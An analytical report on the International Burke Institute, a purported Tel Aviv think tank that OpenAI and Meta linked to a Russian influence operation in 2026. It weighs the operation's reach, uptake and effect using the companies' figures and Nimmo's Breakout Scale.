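# Reach and Significance of the International Burke Institute Influence Operation

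## The institute, its exposure and the two findings

The International Burke Institute (IBI) is a self-described think tank with an address in Tel Aviv. It publishes articles, country reports and a world ranking of national sovereignty. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, named IBI as the centre of an influence operation from Russia. An influence operation is a deceptive, organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The companies presented their evidence in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and a short case study in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence office called the Foreign Malign Influence Center, then reviewed the case in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* for the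 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. OpenAI and Brandt agree that few people saw the operation's posts, but that the case still matters because of the institution behind them.

### What IBI claimed to be

IBI calls itself an "expert community". It claims to publish "original research and analytical materials" and to keep an open library of scholarship on sovereignty, "with full source attribution", according to its self-description in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. OpenAI checked a sample of IBI's articles and found that most were copies, some under the wrong author's name. IBI also listed the United Nations, UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as partners. All five denied ever working with it, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think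 tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026).

The institute's main product is the Burke Sovereignty Index. According to Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, an investigation for the Czech outlet investigace.cz, IBI claims to score nearly 200 countries, almost all in the world, on how independent they really are. The scores cover seven fields, including politics, the economy, the military and "cognitive sovereignty". The United States ranks first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. Šlerka remarks that the index does not look like propaganda at first sight, and a crude propaganda ranking would hardly put the United States first.

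The slant comes from how IBI uses the scores. A high score lets it present a country as having sovereignty to lose. In one of its country reports, Donald Trump arrives in Beijing with the highest sovereignty score in the world and voluntarily gives up some of that autonomy while there. Meta describes a similar general storyline, in which the operators cited the index to argue that certain countries were losing their sovereignty to the US and to institutions such as NATO and the EU.

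### The three parts of the operation

OpenAI regards the website as the core of the operation. It held the index, the country reports, the list of experts and the academic articles. The ChatGPT users in Russia used ChatGPT mainly for the second part of the operation, the social media accounts that promoted the site, and did not use OpenAI's models to write the website's material.

These users wrote their prompts in Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. They asked for posts and comments, mostly in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic clue that the writer was Russian. The results appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some accounts bore IBI's name and logo, while others seemed to belong to ordinary people but did little except share IBI articles. On Substack, the operators also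 used the IBI account to reply to strangers' posts on various topics, usually adding a request to follow IBI.

Meta found another set of accounts on Instagram, where the operators posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. They used AI to make profile photos of these invented people, known as synthetic personas, and videos of them talking to the camera.

The third part, a group of about a dozen Telegram channels on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, was more loosely tied to IBI. One ChatGPT user who produced IBI content also made logos for these channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Another wrote German posts for one of them, Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), criticising Ukraine, the EU and the German government. American Observer presented itself as a US outlet, though its profile promised "a totally unhackneyed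 perspective on hazzy". Only some of the channels mentioned IBI or shared its posts, and they did so only occasionally. This complicates any count of the operation's audience, since the channels had far more subscribers than IBI's own accounts, and a reader of Lahme Ente may never have come across the institute.

### From registration to exposure

Nobody has established exactly when IBI began publishing. Šlerka found that the domain held only a placeholder page in July 2025, and dates the start of intensive activity to late summer. In the Fortune report *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found nothing on the site before October 2025. The articles in OpenAI's sample carry dates from September 2025 onward. These findings can all be correct, because the archive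 holds a page only from the days when its software visited, and a website's owner can put any date on an article. Even if the earliest date is right, IBI was active for only about a year before OpenAI exposed it, so every count of its views and citations covers a short period.

Meta published its findings on 27 August, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), two days after OpenAI. Meta found the network after reviewing information from OpenAI, so the two exposures are not independent discoveries, although Meta then drew on its own records of the accounts. The account of later events comes largely from *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) by CRC, a research group that studies influence operations and published one of the October investigations itself.

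| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | Registration of the website's domain | Šlerka |
| July 2025 | Registration of IBI as a nonprofit organisation in Israel | The Insider |
| Late summer to October 2025 | First content on the site | Šlerka; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its report; Le Monde covers it the same day | OpenAI; The Jerusalem Post |
| 26 August 2026 | IBI issues a denial | The Jerusalem Post |
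| 27 August 2026 | Meta publishes its threat report | Axios |
| 3 September 2026 | CFR publishes Brandt's analysis | Brandt |
| 7–8 October 2026 | Šlerka's investigation appears in Czech, then in English | Šlerka |
| 22 October 2026 | CRC and several news outlets publish investigations; hackers replace the site with a parody | CRC |
| 29 October 2026 | IBI's new director protests against the hack | CRC |
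| By 2 November 2026 | IBI has restored the site and is publishing again | CRC |

### Denial, parody and return

IBI directed its denial at the French newspaper Le Monde, which had described it as a "real-fake Israeli think tank". In the statement, IBI called itself "The Burke International Institute", reversing two words of its own name, and said that it "strongly rejects" the newspaper's claims. IBI wrote that it chose Tel Aviv deliberately because Israel offers "a natural setting for independent thought". Its main argument, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, was that third parties citing an IBI publication or the index does not in itself prove cooperation, coordination or funding.

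This argument is fair in general, and it points to a real gap in the evidence. OpenAI saw traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, and said it could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. But the argument does not fit what OpenAI found on Substack, where comments generated by ChatGPT users in Russia appeared under the IBI account. A third party does not normally post from an institute's own account. Meta went further and attributed the creation of the think tank itself to the operators. IBI issued its statement a day before Meta published, so it could not have answered that charge.

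Brandt points to other gaps. IBI did not respond to UNICEF's denial of any partnership and kept listing UNICEF as a partner. Nobody signed the statement, and IBI did not list a founder or leader anywhere. However, its staff were evidently reading the coverage. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that, after OpenAI had published, the site replaced a false author's name on one copied article with the name of one of the article's real authors.

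Within hours of the investigations' publication on 22 October, hackers took over IBI's website and its main Telegram channel. They kept the logo, initials and solemn tone, but renamed the institute the "Ilya Boxer Institute" and turned it into an underwear catalogue. The name refers to Ilya Gambashidze, who heads the Social Design Agency (SDA), a sanctioned Moscow firm that plans influence operations for the Kremlin and whose leaked papers include a plan for an Israeli think tank. The hackers replaced the country rankings with "The Boxer Sovereignty Index, 2026 Edition", which included pictures of Gambashidze modelling the underwear.

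A group called Rotten Reliable News claimed the attack the next day. It took its name from Reliable Recent News, an outlet in the SDA's Doppelgänger campaign, whose operators make fake copies of well-known news sites. CRC could not establish who is in the group or who pays for it. The group said the break-in was easy because anyone with an ordinary user account could become an administrator. The hackers, who oppose IBI but had been inside its platform, called it a "dirty vibe coded site", meaning that its makers had let an AI tool write the code with little checking.

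IBI recovered both its site and its Telegram channel. On 29 October its newly appointed director, Roy Jankelowitz, called the hack a crime under Israeli law and said IBI had reported it to the authorities. The site was publishing new posts by 2 November. On 16 November 2026, almost three months after the institute's exposure, CRC found that the channel had also resumed regular posting and therefore rated the disruption a limited achievement. Jankelowitz's appointment also gave IBI the named leader that Brandt had looked for in September.

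### The two findings

OpenAI judged that the operation's immediate impact "appears to have been limited". It saw the operation's significance more in "the infrastructure it had built" than in "the audience it reached". It also said this was the first Russia-linked operation it had disrupted that "went to such elaborate lengths".

That last claim compares IBI only with other Russian operations that OpenAI itself had disrupted since the start of the war in Ukraine. OpenAI has been reporting on such cases for about two and a half years. By "elaborate" it meant how the operation was built, above all the sovereignty index, which it singled out as the most notable feature. It was not judging whether the operation worked.

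The label "most complex" belongs to Dark Clark, a different Russian operation, and OpenAI's report does not apply it to IBI. OpenAI described Dark Clark on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, and the label comes from the headline of CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The two operations are easy to confuse because Dark Clark's operators also ran a fake research organisation, but they targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). If "most complex" and "elaborate" mean roughly the same thing, Dark Clark replaced IBI as the record holder after about six weeks.

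Brandt wrote that the operation's reach "was modest" but that its "creation of substantial infrastructure" was certainly notable. Brandt also wrote that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing," foreign information operations.

The two findings are opinions on largely the same facts. Brandt judged reach by the low view counts in OpenAI's report and OpenAI's own rating of the operation. CFR added a check of its own people. IBI had listed at least three current or former CFR experts, and none of them had heard of the institute. CFR takes no institutional position on policy, so the finding is Brandt's alone. The summary at the top of the article goes beyond OpenAI's evidence, since it credits ChatGPT with building the institute, whereas OpenAI saw its model produce promotional posts and some channel logos.

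### Reach, uptake and effect

OpenAI and Brandt both contrast a small audience with a substantial institution. Testing that contrast requires distinguishing reach, uptake and effect. *Reach* is the number of people who saw or could have seen the material, measured in views, followers or subscribers. *Uptake* is use of the material by people outside the operation, such as a newspaper, scholar or politician citing it. *Effect* is a change in what people believe or do that would not have happened without the material.

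If IBI posts a link to its report on France and 300 people see it, the reach is 300. Suppose one of them, a columnist, cites France's sovereignty score in an article with 50,000 readers. That citation is uptake, and counting the audience of IBI's own accounts would miss those readers. If 100 of them come to believe that France no longer controls its own affairs, but 90 would have believed it anyway because of other news, the effect is ten people.

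A small direct audience is therefore weak evidence of a small effect if it includes even one person who writes for many others. Uptake does not guarantee an effect either, since the columnist's readers may skim past the number. Effect is the hardest of the three to observe, because it requires comparing what readers think with what they would have thought without the column. Neither OpenAI nor Meta attempted this comparison. Under the heading "Impact", OpenAI gave view counts, subscriber numbers and a rating of how far the material had spread, which are mostly measures of reach, with some hints of uptake.

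A website, a list of experts and an index are infrastructure, a means of winning uptake later, and don't count as any of the three. OpenAI wrote of "assets that could be scaled over time", so its claim about significance is partly a forecast, which evidence of uptake can strengthen or weaken. Šlerka reports some uptake already, with the index and several of IBI's studies making their way into reputable media and academic texts.

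## What OpenAI and Meta counted

Almost every public figure for IBI's reach comes from OpenAI or Meta, and the two companies counted different things. OpenAI looked at posts and channels it could connect to its ChatGPT users. Meta counted followers and advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The numbers are small except on Telegram, where the channels' subscriptions outnumber the followers Meta counted by at least 300 to one. The operation's apparent size therefore depends mostly on whether those channels belong in the total.

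### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported that typical social media posts received few views and that IBI's official accounts had few subscribers. It gave numbers only for the Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The word "typical" allows for exceptions, and a few successful posts often collect most of the views on a social network. If the operators published 100 posts, of which 99 got 50 views each and one got 100,000, the typical post would have 50 views but the total would be 104,950. OpenAI published neither a total nor a figure for the most successful post. It judged the overall impact to be limited, so it probably found no post with a very large audience, but outsiders cannot check this or tell how few views counted as "low".

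The news coverage adds almost no measurements of its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez and Brandt both relied on OpenAI's description of the views. Der Spiegel put the Telegram channel Lahme Ente at about 20,000 subscribers, according to Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*. That fits the top of OpenAI's range, but both may have taken their figures from the subscriber count that Telegram displays on the channel.

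### A dozen Telegram channels

If each of the dozen channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 subscribers, the total lies between these two figures:

- 12 × 10,000 = 120,000 subscriptions
- 12 × 20,000 = 240,000 subscriptions

This total counts subscriptions, not the people in IBI's audience, so someone who follows three of the channels is counted three times. Overlap is probably most common among channels about the same country, since a reader interested in German politics has little reason to follow a channel about Türkiye.

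Debunk.org, a group that tracks disinformation, had the same problem with advertising. Its *Trusted Flagger 2025 report* gives a combined EU reach of 2.34 billion for about 5.9 million ads that Meta removed after the group's reports, although the EU has only about 450 million inhabitants. Debunk.org explained that the total can count the same person once for each ad they saw.

Some subscribers may also be fake. Nobody has shown that the operators bought followers for these channels, but accounts are available for such purposes. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. It also removed an Israeli influence-for-hire network that used automated accounts to post AI-generated comments and make its main accounts look popular, a method its operators called "Mother-Child". Meta could detect this activity on its own services,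 but it doesn't have comparable access to Telegram.

The largest correction is to exclude the channels that never mentioned IBI. If four of the twelve mentioned it, the total falls to between 40,000 and 80,000 subscriptions, and many of those subscribers would still have missed the occasional post about the institute. View counts on the posts that mentioned IBI, which Telegram displays under each post, would be a better measure. OpenAI did not publish those counts and named only two of the channels, Lahme Ente and American Observer, so outsiders cannot easily collect the counts themselves.

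Recent headlines on Lahme Ente, one of the channels, included "What Is NATO Hiding From Us?" and "Europe's Inevitable Downfall", according to Ynetnews. Its subscribers were getting political messages similar to IBI's, even if they had never heard of the institute. The size of the channels' audience is therefore a poor guide to how many people knew of IBI, but a much better one to how many might have seen the operators' views. However, the evidence linking the channels to IBI is mainly a ChatGPT user's requests, along with occasional shared posts.

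### Meta's figures

Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 8 Instagram accounts and 9 Facebook Pages, which are public profiles for organisations or brands. About 200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 200 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

Meta's method avoids part of the Telegram problem because it counts an account that followed all nine Pages only once. But the same person could appear in both the Facebook and Instagram figures, so the figures represent at most about 400 separate followers. Some of these may have been the operators' own accounts. Meta gave no figure for the friends or followers of the seven personal Facebook accounts.

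Meta described nine case studies in similar terms, so readers can compare IBI with other covert networks. The table's last column shows ad spending divided by the sum of the two follower counts. A dash means Meta gave no figure.

| Origin and main targets | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending | Spending per follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; several continents | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 | under $0.001 |
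| France and Spain; France and francophone Africa | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 | $0.11 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 23,600 | 77,200 | – | – |
| Iran; United States | – | 79,400 | – | – |
| Russia; Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | – | $27,600 | $0.43 |
| Iran; Nigeria, South Africa and East Africa | 12,800 | 4,200 | – | – |
| Russia; Hungary | 15,200 | – | $1,400 | $0.09 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; Europe and the United States | – | 500 | – | – |
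| Russia (IBI); the West, mainly France | 200 | 200 | $6,400 | $16 |

IBI had the fewest followers of the nine networks, slightly fewer than the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria. The median network had about 64,600, more than 160 times as many as IBI. Yet IBI's operators were the third-largest advertisers among the five networks for which Meta reported ad spending. They were evidently willing to pay for attention, but they gained few followers on Meta's services.

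IBI's reach on Instagram was negligible by the standard Meta applied to the Iranian network aimed at the United States. That network had about 400 times as many Instagram followers as IBI, yet Meta told Axios that its reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited".

Even the lower estimate of 120,000 Telegram subscriptions exceeds the Iranian network's 79,400 Instagram followers, although the Telegram total may count the same people more than once and the Instagram figure counts each account once. An analyst could therefore call the IBI operation fairly large if they included the Telegram channels, but would call it tiny if they counted only the accounts promoting the institute.

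Follower counts were a poor guide to uptake for both the Iranian network and IBI. The Iranian network had more followers, and its operators tagged real journalists and politicians and messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose working together. None of these attempts succeeded, a Meta spokesperson told Axios. IBI had almost no followers on the same platforms, yet it achieved the uptake that Šlerka reported.

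### Ad spending per follower

IBI looks very inefficient in the last column of the table. Its operators spent $6,400 and had about 400 followers, or $16 per follower. The network from France and Spain spent $21,400 and had 189,600 followers, or about 11 cents per follower, so IBI spent roughly 140 times as much for each one.

The ratio's first weakness is its small denominator. Meta appears to round followers to the nearest hundred, so each figure of "about 200" could mean anything from 150 to 250. That alone puts the cost per follower between $13 and $21. If the same 200 people followed IBI on both services, it rises to $32. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap is real, because none of these adjustments brings IBI's cost close to 11 cents.

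More important, the two networks probably wanted different things from their ads. The French and Spanish operation bought ads to gain followers. It first ran patriotic ads without political content to build an audience of real people, then put political posts into their feeds. Meta did not explain what IBI's ads were for. If they sent people to the institute's website, someone could click, read a country report and leave without following any account. The ratio would include the money spent on the ad but not the visit.

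The Israeli network's cost per follower is distorted in the opposite direction. It is by far the lowest because the network spent only about $100 on ads, but the calculation leaves out the cost of creating and operating its 1,044 Instagram accounts. It also treats all followers as real, which is doubtful because the network used clusters of automated accounts to fake engagement.

Meta did not report how many people saw IBI's ads, which would be a more useful figure. At an illustrative price of $10 per thousand displays, $6,400 would buy 640,000 displays, far more than 400 followers would suggest. The number of people reached may have been smaller, since one user may see the same ad several times. Meta's public Ad Library estimates how many accounts in the EU saw each ad at least once, which is the reach figure that Debunk.org used. France was the network's main target on Meta's services,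 so the library may contain estimates for some of IBI's ads.

The $6,400 is also not the operation's total cost. Leaked documents show a budget of about $80,000 for the project's first six months, plus about 3 million roubles a month for producing content, working with opinion leaders and accommodation. These figures come from ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, a Ukrainian account of an investigation by VSquare, Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim. They are planned budgets, so actual spending may have differed. The same investigation found a journalist who first admitted to taking cash for spreading IBI's material and later tried to retract the admission. Advertising records and follower counts would not include such a payment or the journalist's readers.

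### What the companies could see

OpenAI can see users' prompts and the answers they receive. It can search public platforms for the generated text, find the account that posted it and read any view and follower counts shown there. The requests for logos and summaries also linked the Telegram channels to the people promoting IBI. Someone looking only at Telegram would not have had this evidence.

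OpenAI's method misses anything the operators wrote themselves or produced with another company's model, including the material on IBI's website. OpenAI could view the site like any other visitor, but its records of ChatGPT use could not show how many people read it.

Meta has better information about a smaller area. It knows which accounts followed the network and how the operators paid for ads, including the currency. It noted that the operation was also active on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X, but gave no audience figures for those platforms. Meta published technical identifiers from the case on GitHub so that other companies and researchers could look for related activity.

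The most serious omission is traffic to IBI's website. OpenAI and Brandt both emphasize the institution, but neither published the number of people who visited its site, and there appears to be no other public count. Whoever runs the site could get that number from its server records. There also appears to be no independent total for the operation's audience on X, TikTok or YouTube. A few hundred visits from academics and journalists would mean something quite different from 100,000 accidental clicks on ads, and it is impossible to tell from the available figures which is closer to the truth.

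Neither company's figures include visitors to websites that imitated magazines such as Forbes and Rolling Stone, where Šlerka also found IBI's content. The figures also leave out people who received an IBI report by email, in a private chat or at a conference. There may also be accounts that neither company found. CRC analysts have since traced a long-running infrastructure behind the institute, according to Britské listy's *Mapování infrastruktury ovlivňování spojené s Ruskem* (2026).

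Most of these gaps lead to an undercount of IBI's audience, since unseen accounts and readers can only add to it. Duplicate and fake subscribers, especially on Telegram, lead to an overcount. The companies' figures therefore support only the conclusion that few users followed IBI on Facebook and Instagram and that its typical posts elsewhere did poorly. They do not set an upper limit on how many people came across its work.

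### Routine reporting by AI labs

In response to the case, Brandt argues that AI labs should report threats as routinely as social media companies do, because labs can see activity that platforms and governments may not. Regular reports would create a public record of foreign influence operations, give journalists and researchers leads, and help other companies act.

The IBI case is good evidence for the last two benefits. Meta found its part of the network after OpenAI shared information, and CRC and several news organisations then investigated the institute. The potential value is also larger than one case suggests. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every covert network it described in August, so AI companies may hold traces of many operations they have not yet noticed.

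OpenAI already publishes such reports, including the one on Dark Clark, which also described an Iranian operation called Bogus Bylines. Brandt's proposal would therefore change less for OpenAI than for labs that publish little or nothing. For OpenAI, the main improvement would be a fixed schedule and consistent figures.

Meta's routine reports on influence operations have become less frequent since 2021. The company published its first report on information operations in 2017. According to its list of threat disruptions, it issued monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour (its term for networks of accounts that use false identities together) for most of 2020 and 2021, then moved to quarterly reports in 2022. According to a later version of the list, it combined two quarters in December 2025 and began calling its reports semiannual in March 2026. Under a semiannual schedule, an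 operation as short-lived as IBI's could run for months before the public learned of it, unless the company published urgent cases separately.

Consistent reporting might help more than frequent reporting. Meta describes follower counts in nearly the same words each time, so its networks fit into one table. OpenAI's "low numbers of views" cannot go into such a table. Brandt did not propose a format, but a lab could state how many posts it matched to its users, their total and median views, and the views of the most-viewed post. It could also list the accounts and channels so that others could check the counts, at least until the platforms removed those accounts and channels.

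A lab can sometimes also count how often others pick up an operation's material. In Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors under the names of fake journalists, and real media outlets published nearly 100 of the articles, according to CNA. Because the pitches passed through ChatGPT, OpenAI could look for the resulting articles. IBI's operators mainly asked for promotional posts, so OpenAI would have learned much less from their prompts about who was citing the institute.

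Regular reports would not give AI labs access to website traffic or private messages. Each company could still choose which cases to publish and how to describe its success in stopping them, unless outsiders could examine the underlying posts. Some operators would also stay hidden, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no AI company receives the prompts. More operators might do this if regular reporting made commercial chatbots riskier to use.

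## How the Breakout Scale rates the operation

OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the lower end of Category Three on the six-category Breakout Scale, and Brandt repeated the rating nine days later. The scale ranks an influence operation by where its material has spread, from a single group on one platform up to government policy. OpenAI's rating is defensible for the operation as a whole, but it rests mainly on Telegram channels that seldom mentioned IBI. The accounts promoting the institute would probably reach only Category Two on their own. If an established newspaper used the index uncritically, the operation would rise to Category Four.

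### The six categories

*The Breakout Scale*, Ben Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, proposed the scale for researchers who have to judge an operation while it is still running. They rarely know what the operators want to achieve and cannot easily survey the people who saw the posts, so Nimmo based the scale on evidence that others can observe and check.

A researcher rates an operation by how many platforms carry its material and how many communities see it. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities' public statements as well as social networks. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. The examples below come from a fuller account that Nimmo wrote for a Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

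| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | Twitter bots repost each other's messages, but no other users do |
| Two | It appears on several platforms without leaving the community where it started, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
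| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela picked up posts from the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | The Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in a 2017 article about Starbucks |
| Five | A politician, pop star or other celebrity repeats it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presented documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
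| Six | It leads to concrete action, such as a policy response, or creates a credible risk of it | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

A large following does not raise the category by itself. A fiercely partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers can stay in Category One if those followers already agree with it and nobody shares its posts. Category Four matters because a newspaper brings the material to people who may not use social media and gives it the paper's credibility. Nimmo ranked celebrities higher still because a candidate's remark can set off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star reaches people who take no interest in the news.

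### From Category One to Category Three

The IBI operation rates at least Category Two, because OpenAI found the operators' posts on five platforms and Meta found more on Instagram. Category Three also requires that its material reached real communities on those platforms.

OpenAI wrote that there were "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences", but did not say what they were. It reported in its discussion of impact that typical posts got few views and IBI's official accounts had small followings, which both suggest little breakout. Only the much larger followings of the Telegram channels suggest more. The operators' replies on Substack might also be evidence of breakout, because they appeared under real users' posts, where those users' readers could see them. But OpenAI did not report that anyone shared or answered them.

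The channels covered five countries, so they probably reached several distinct communities. On their own, they would fit the second version of Category Two, which is several communities on one platform. The posts on other platforms raise the operation to Category Three under the 2020 wording, which requires only that an operation spread across multiple social media platforms and reach multiple communities. Nimmo's 2022 essay is stricter, since it describes multiple communities sharing the material on each platform. OpenAI reported no such sharing on X, LinkedIn or Facebook, so its published evidence hardly supports a rating above the "lower end" of Category Three.

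Even that rating may be too high. People who subscribed to Lahme Ente because they already distrusted NATO are much like the followers of the partisan Facebook page in Nimmo's example. Forwards from unconnected channels would be better evidence of breakout than subscriptions, but the report contains none.

Without the Telegram channels, the operation consists of accounts on several platforms, with few views and no reported sharing. This looks like Secondary Infektion's usual activity, which Nimmo put in Category Two. OpenAI rated the whole operation, but Brandt calls the rating "IBI's level", which credits the institute with an audience that mostly belonged to the channels.

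### Whether press citations meet the test for Category Four

OpenAI's August report does not mention any newspaper or scholar using the index, and the uptake Šlerka found became public only in October. Whether that uptake changes the rating depends on what counts as a breakout into the media.

In the 2020 paper, a Category Four operation leaves social media completely and mainstream media amplify it. Nimmo's 2022 essay adds that the reporting must be uncritical but "need not endorse the operation's claims". Such reporting counts because it brings the claims to new audiences. An article that gives a country's place in the Burke Sovereignty Index, without any warning about the source, would therefore qualify even if its writer had no opinion about Russia. Even a minor use of an operation's material can qualify. In the Los Angeles Times example, the newspaper used the two tweets only as illustrations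 in its coverage of a backlash against Starbucks for promising to hire refugees.

Nimmo's examples of breakout aren't limited to content that started on social media. The operators of Indian Chronicles repeatedly got their articles into the Indian news agency ANI, and Nimmo counts this as a Category Four breakout. So the fact that the index started on a website, where a journalist could have found it through a search engine without seeing any social media posts, doesn't rule out a breakout.

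OpenAI has interpreted the test the same way. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes an operation it named "No Bell", which probably came from Russia. The operation did badly on social media, but African news websites published its long articles, many of them under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. Godsin's biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a job at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. OpenAI rated the operation "towards the low end of Category 4" because of these articles.

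The No Bell operation is a close precedent for IBI, since both used an invented authority to get into real publications. The main difference is that the African websites published No Bell's own articles, whereas a newspaper citing IBI's index takes only a score or a claim from it. A citation uses less text than a full article, but the Los Angeles Times did not take much text either.

An article would probably still count toward the rating if its placement had been paid for. The same OpenAI report covers "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Some of the campaign's articles appeared in regional Argentine outlets. OpenAI could not confirm how they got there, but still put the campaign at the low end of Category Four.

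Other appearances of IBI's material would not count. The websites imitating Forbes and Rolling Stone are not mainstream media. Academic texts are harder to place, because the scale has no category for them. A journal article may have very few readers and still give the index more authority than a newspaper could, but the categories do not distinguish it from any other specialist publication. Le Monde's report in August does not count either, because it presented the institute as a fake. Nimmo still worries about such publicity, and suggests telling the platforms about a Category Three operation before telling the public, in case careless coverage pushes it into Category Four.

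One uncritical article in an established outlet is enough for the low end of Category Four under the scale's wording. This does not make OpenAI's rating a mistake on the evidence it had published, since Nimmo expects researchers to recalculate as new evidence comes in. The 2022 essay also recommends rating individual moments in long campaigns. Nimmo describes Spamouflage as a Category Two operation that occasionally jumped to Category Five, for example when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. A similar description of IBI might be "usually Category Two, with some Category Four moments", which is more informative than a single number. If a well-known politician quoted the index, that moment would be Category Five.

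### Earlier operations and their ratings

Elaborate operations did not generally get higher ratings in OpenAI's earlier cases, so IBI's place near the middle of the scale is not surprising.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes "Stop News" as consistent with the work of a Russian marketing company. The operation built websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK, and ran YouTube and TikTok channels with an AI-generated newsreader. For the most elaborate videos, the operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video model, then had the whole script translated into French. The results were poor. The main X account had 172 followers, and one video got 63,300 views and another got 87.

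OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the websites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two. The correction matters for IBI because a page on a real website counts as uptake only if someone at the outlet chose to publish it.

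"Fish Food" supplied content to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. According to OpenAI, the users behind Fish Food wrote posts in several languages for Rybar's own accounts and for X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar. One user also worked on proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no sign of these campaigns on the ground and no mainstream outlet that had amplified the posts, and it put Fish Food at the top end of Category Three.

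| Operation | What the operators built or supplied | Largest audience figure OpenAI gave | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News | Fake news websites and videos with an AI newsreader | About 255,000 views in total for 50 YouTube videos | Two, lowered from Three |
| IBI | A research institute with a country index, and social media accounts to promote it | 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Lower end of Three |
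| Fish Food | Posts for Rybar and other accounts | 1.4 million subscribers to Rybar's main channel | Top end of Three |
| No Bell | Articles by an invented expert and Facebook Pages posing as African news outlets | About 3,000 followers of one Page | Low end of Four |

No Bell has the highest rating in the table, although OpenAI banned only one ChatGPT account in the case and the operation's largest reported following was far smaller than Rybar's. The rating depends on what kind of place the material got into, not on the work that went into an operation or the size of its audience. A fake expert whose work a few editors publish can therefore rate higher than a network with over a million subscribers. For the same reason, OpenAI could call IBI the most elaborate Russian operation it had disrupted and still rate it below No Bell.

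Elaborate use of AI did not guarantee views either. A Fish Food user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' followings probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

OpenAI's ratings of IBI and Stop News may be inconsistent. Stop News's most-viewed video had more views than any of IBI's Telegram channels had subscribers, yet OpenAI kept Stop News in Category Two because it saw no evidence that people had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. By the same standard, subscriber counts alone would leave IBI in Category Two. Perhaps OpenAI saw people sharing IBI's posts and did not publish the details.

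### Criticisms of the scale

The most common complaint about the scale is that it measures spread and calls it impact. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to measure impact "without having to measure changes in behavior". Nimmo's 2022 essay uses the more careful phrase "potential impact". He reasons that an operation can influence only people who see its material, so reaching no one is good evidence of failure, but reaching people does not prove success. This is a sound defence of the lower categories. But OpenAI omitted the word "potential" when it wrote that it was using the scale to assess the operation's impact, and a reader could easily take Category Three to mean a moderate effect on public opinion.

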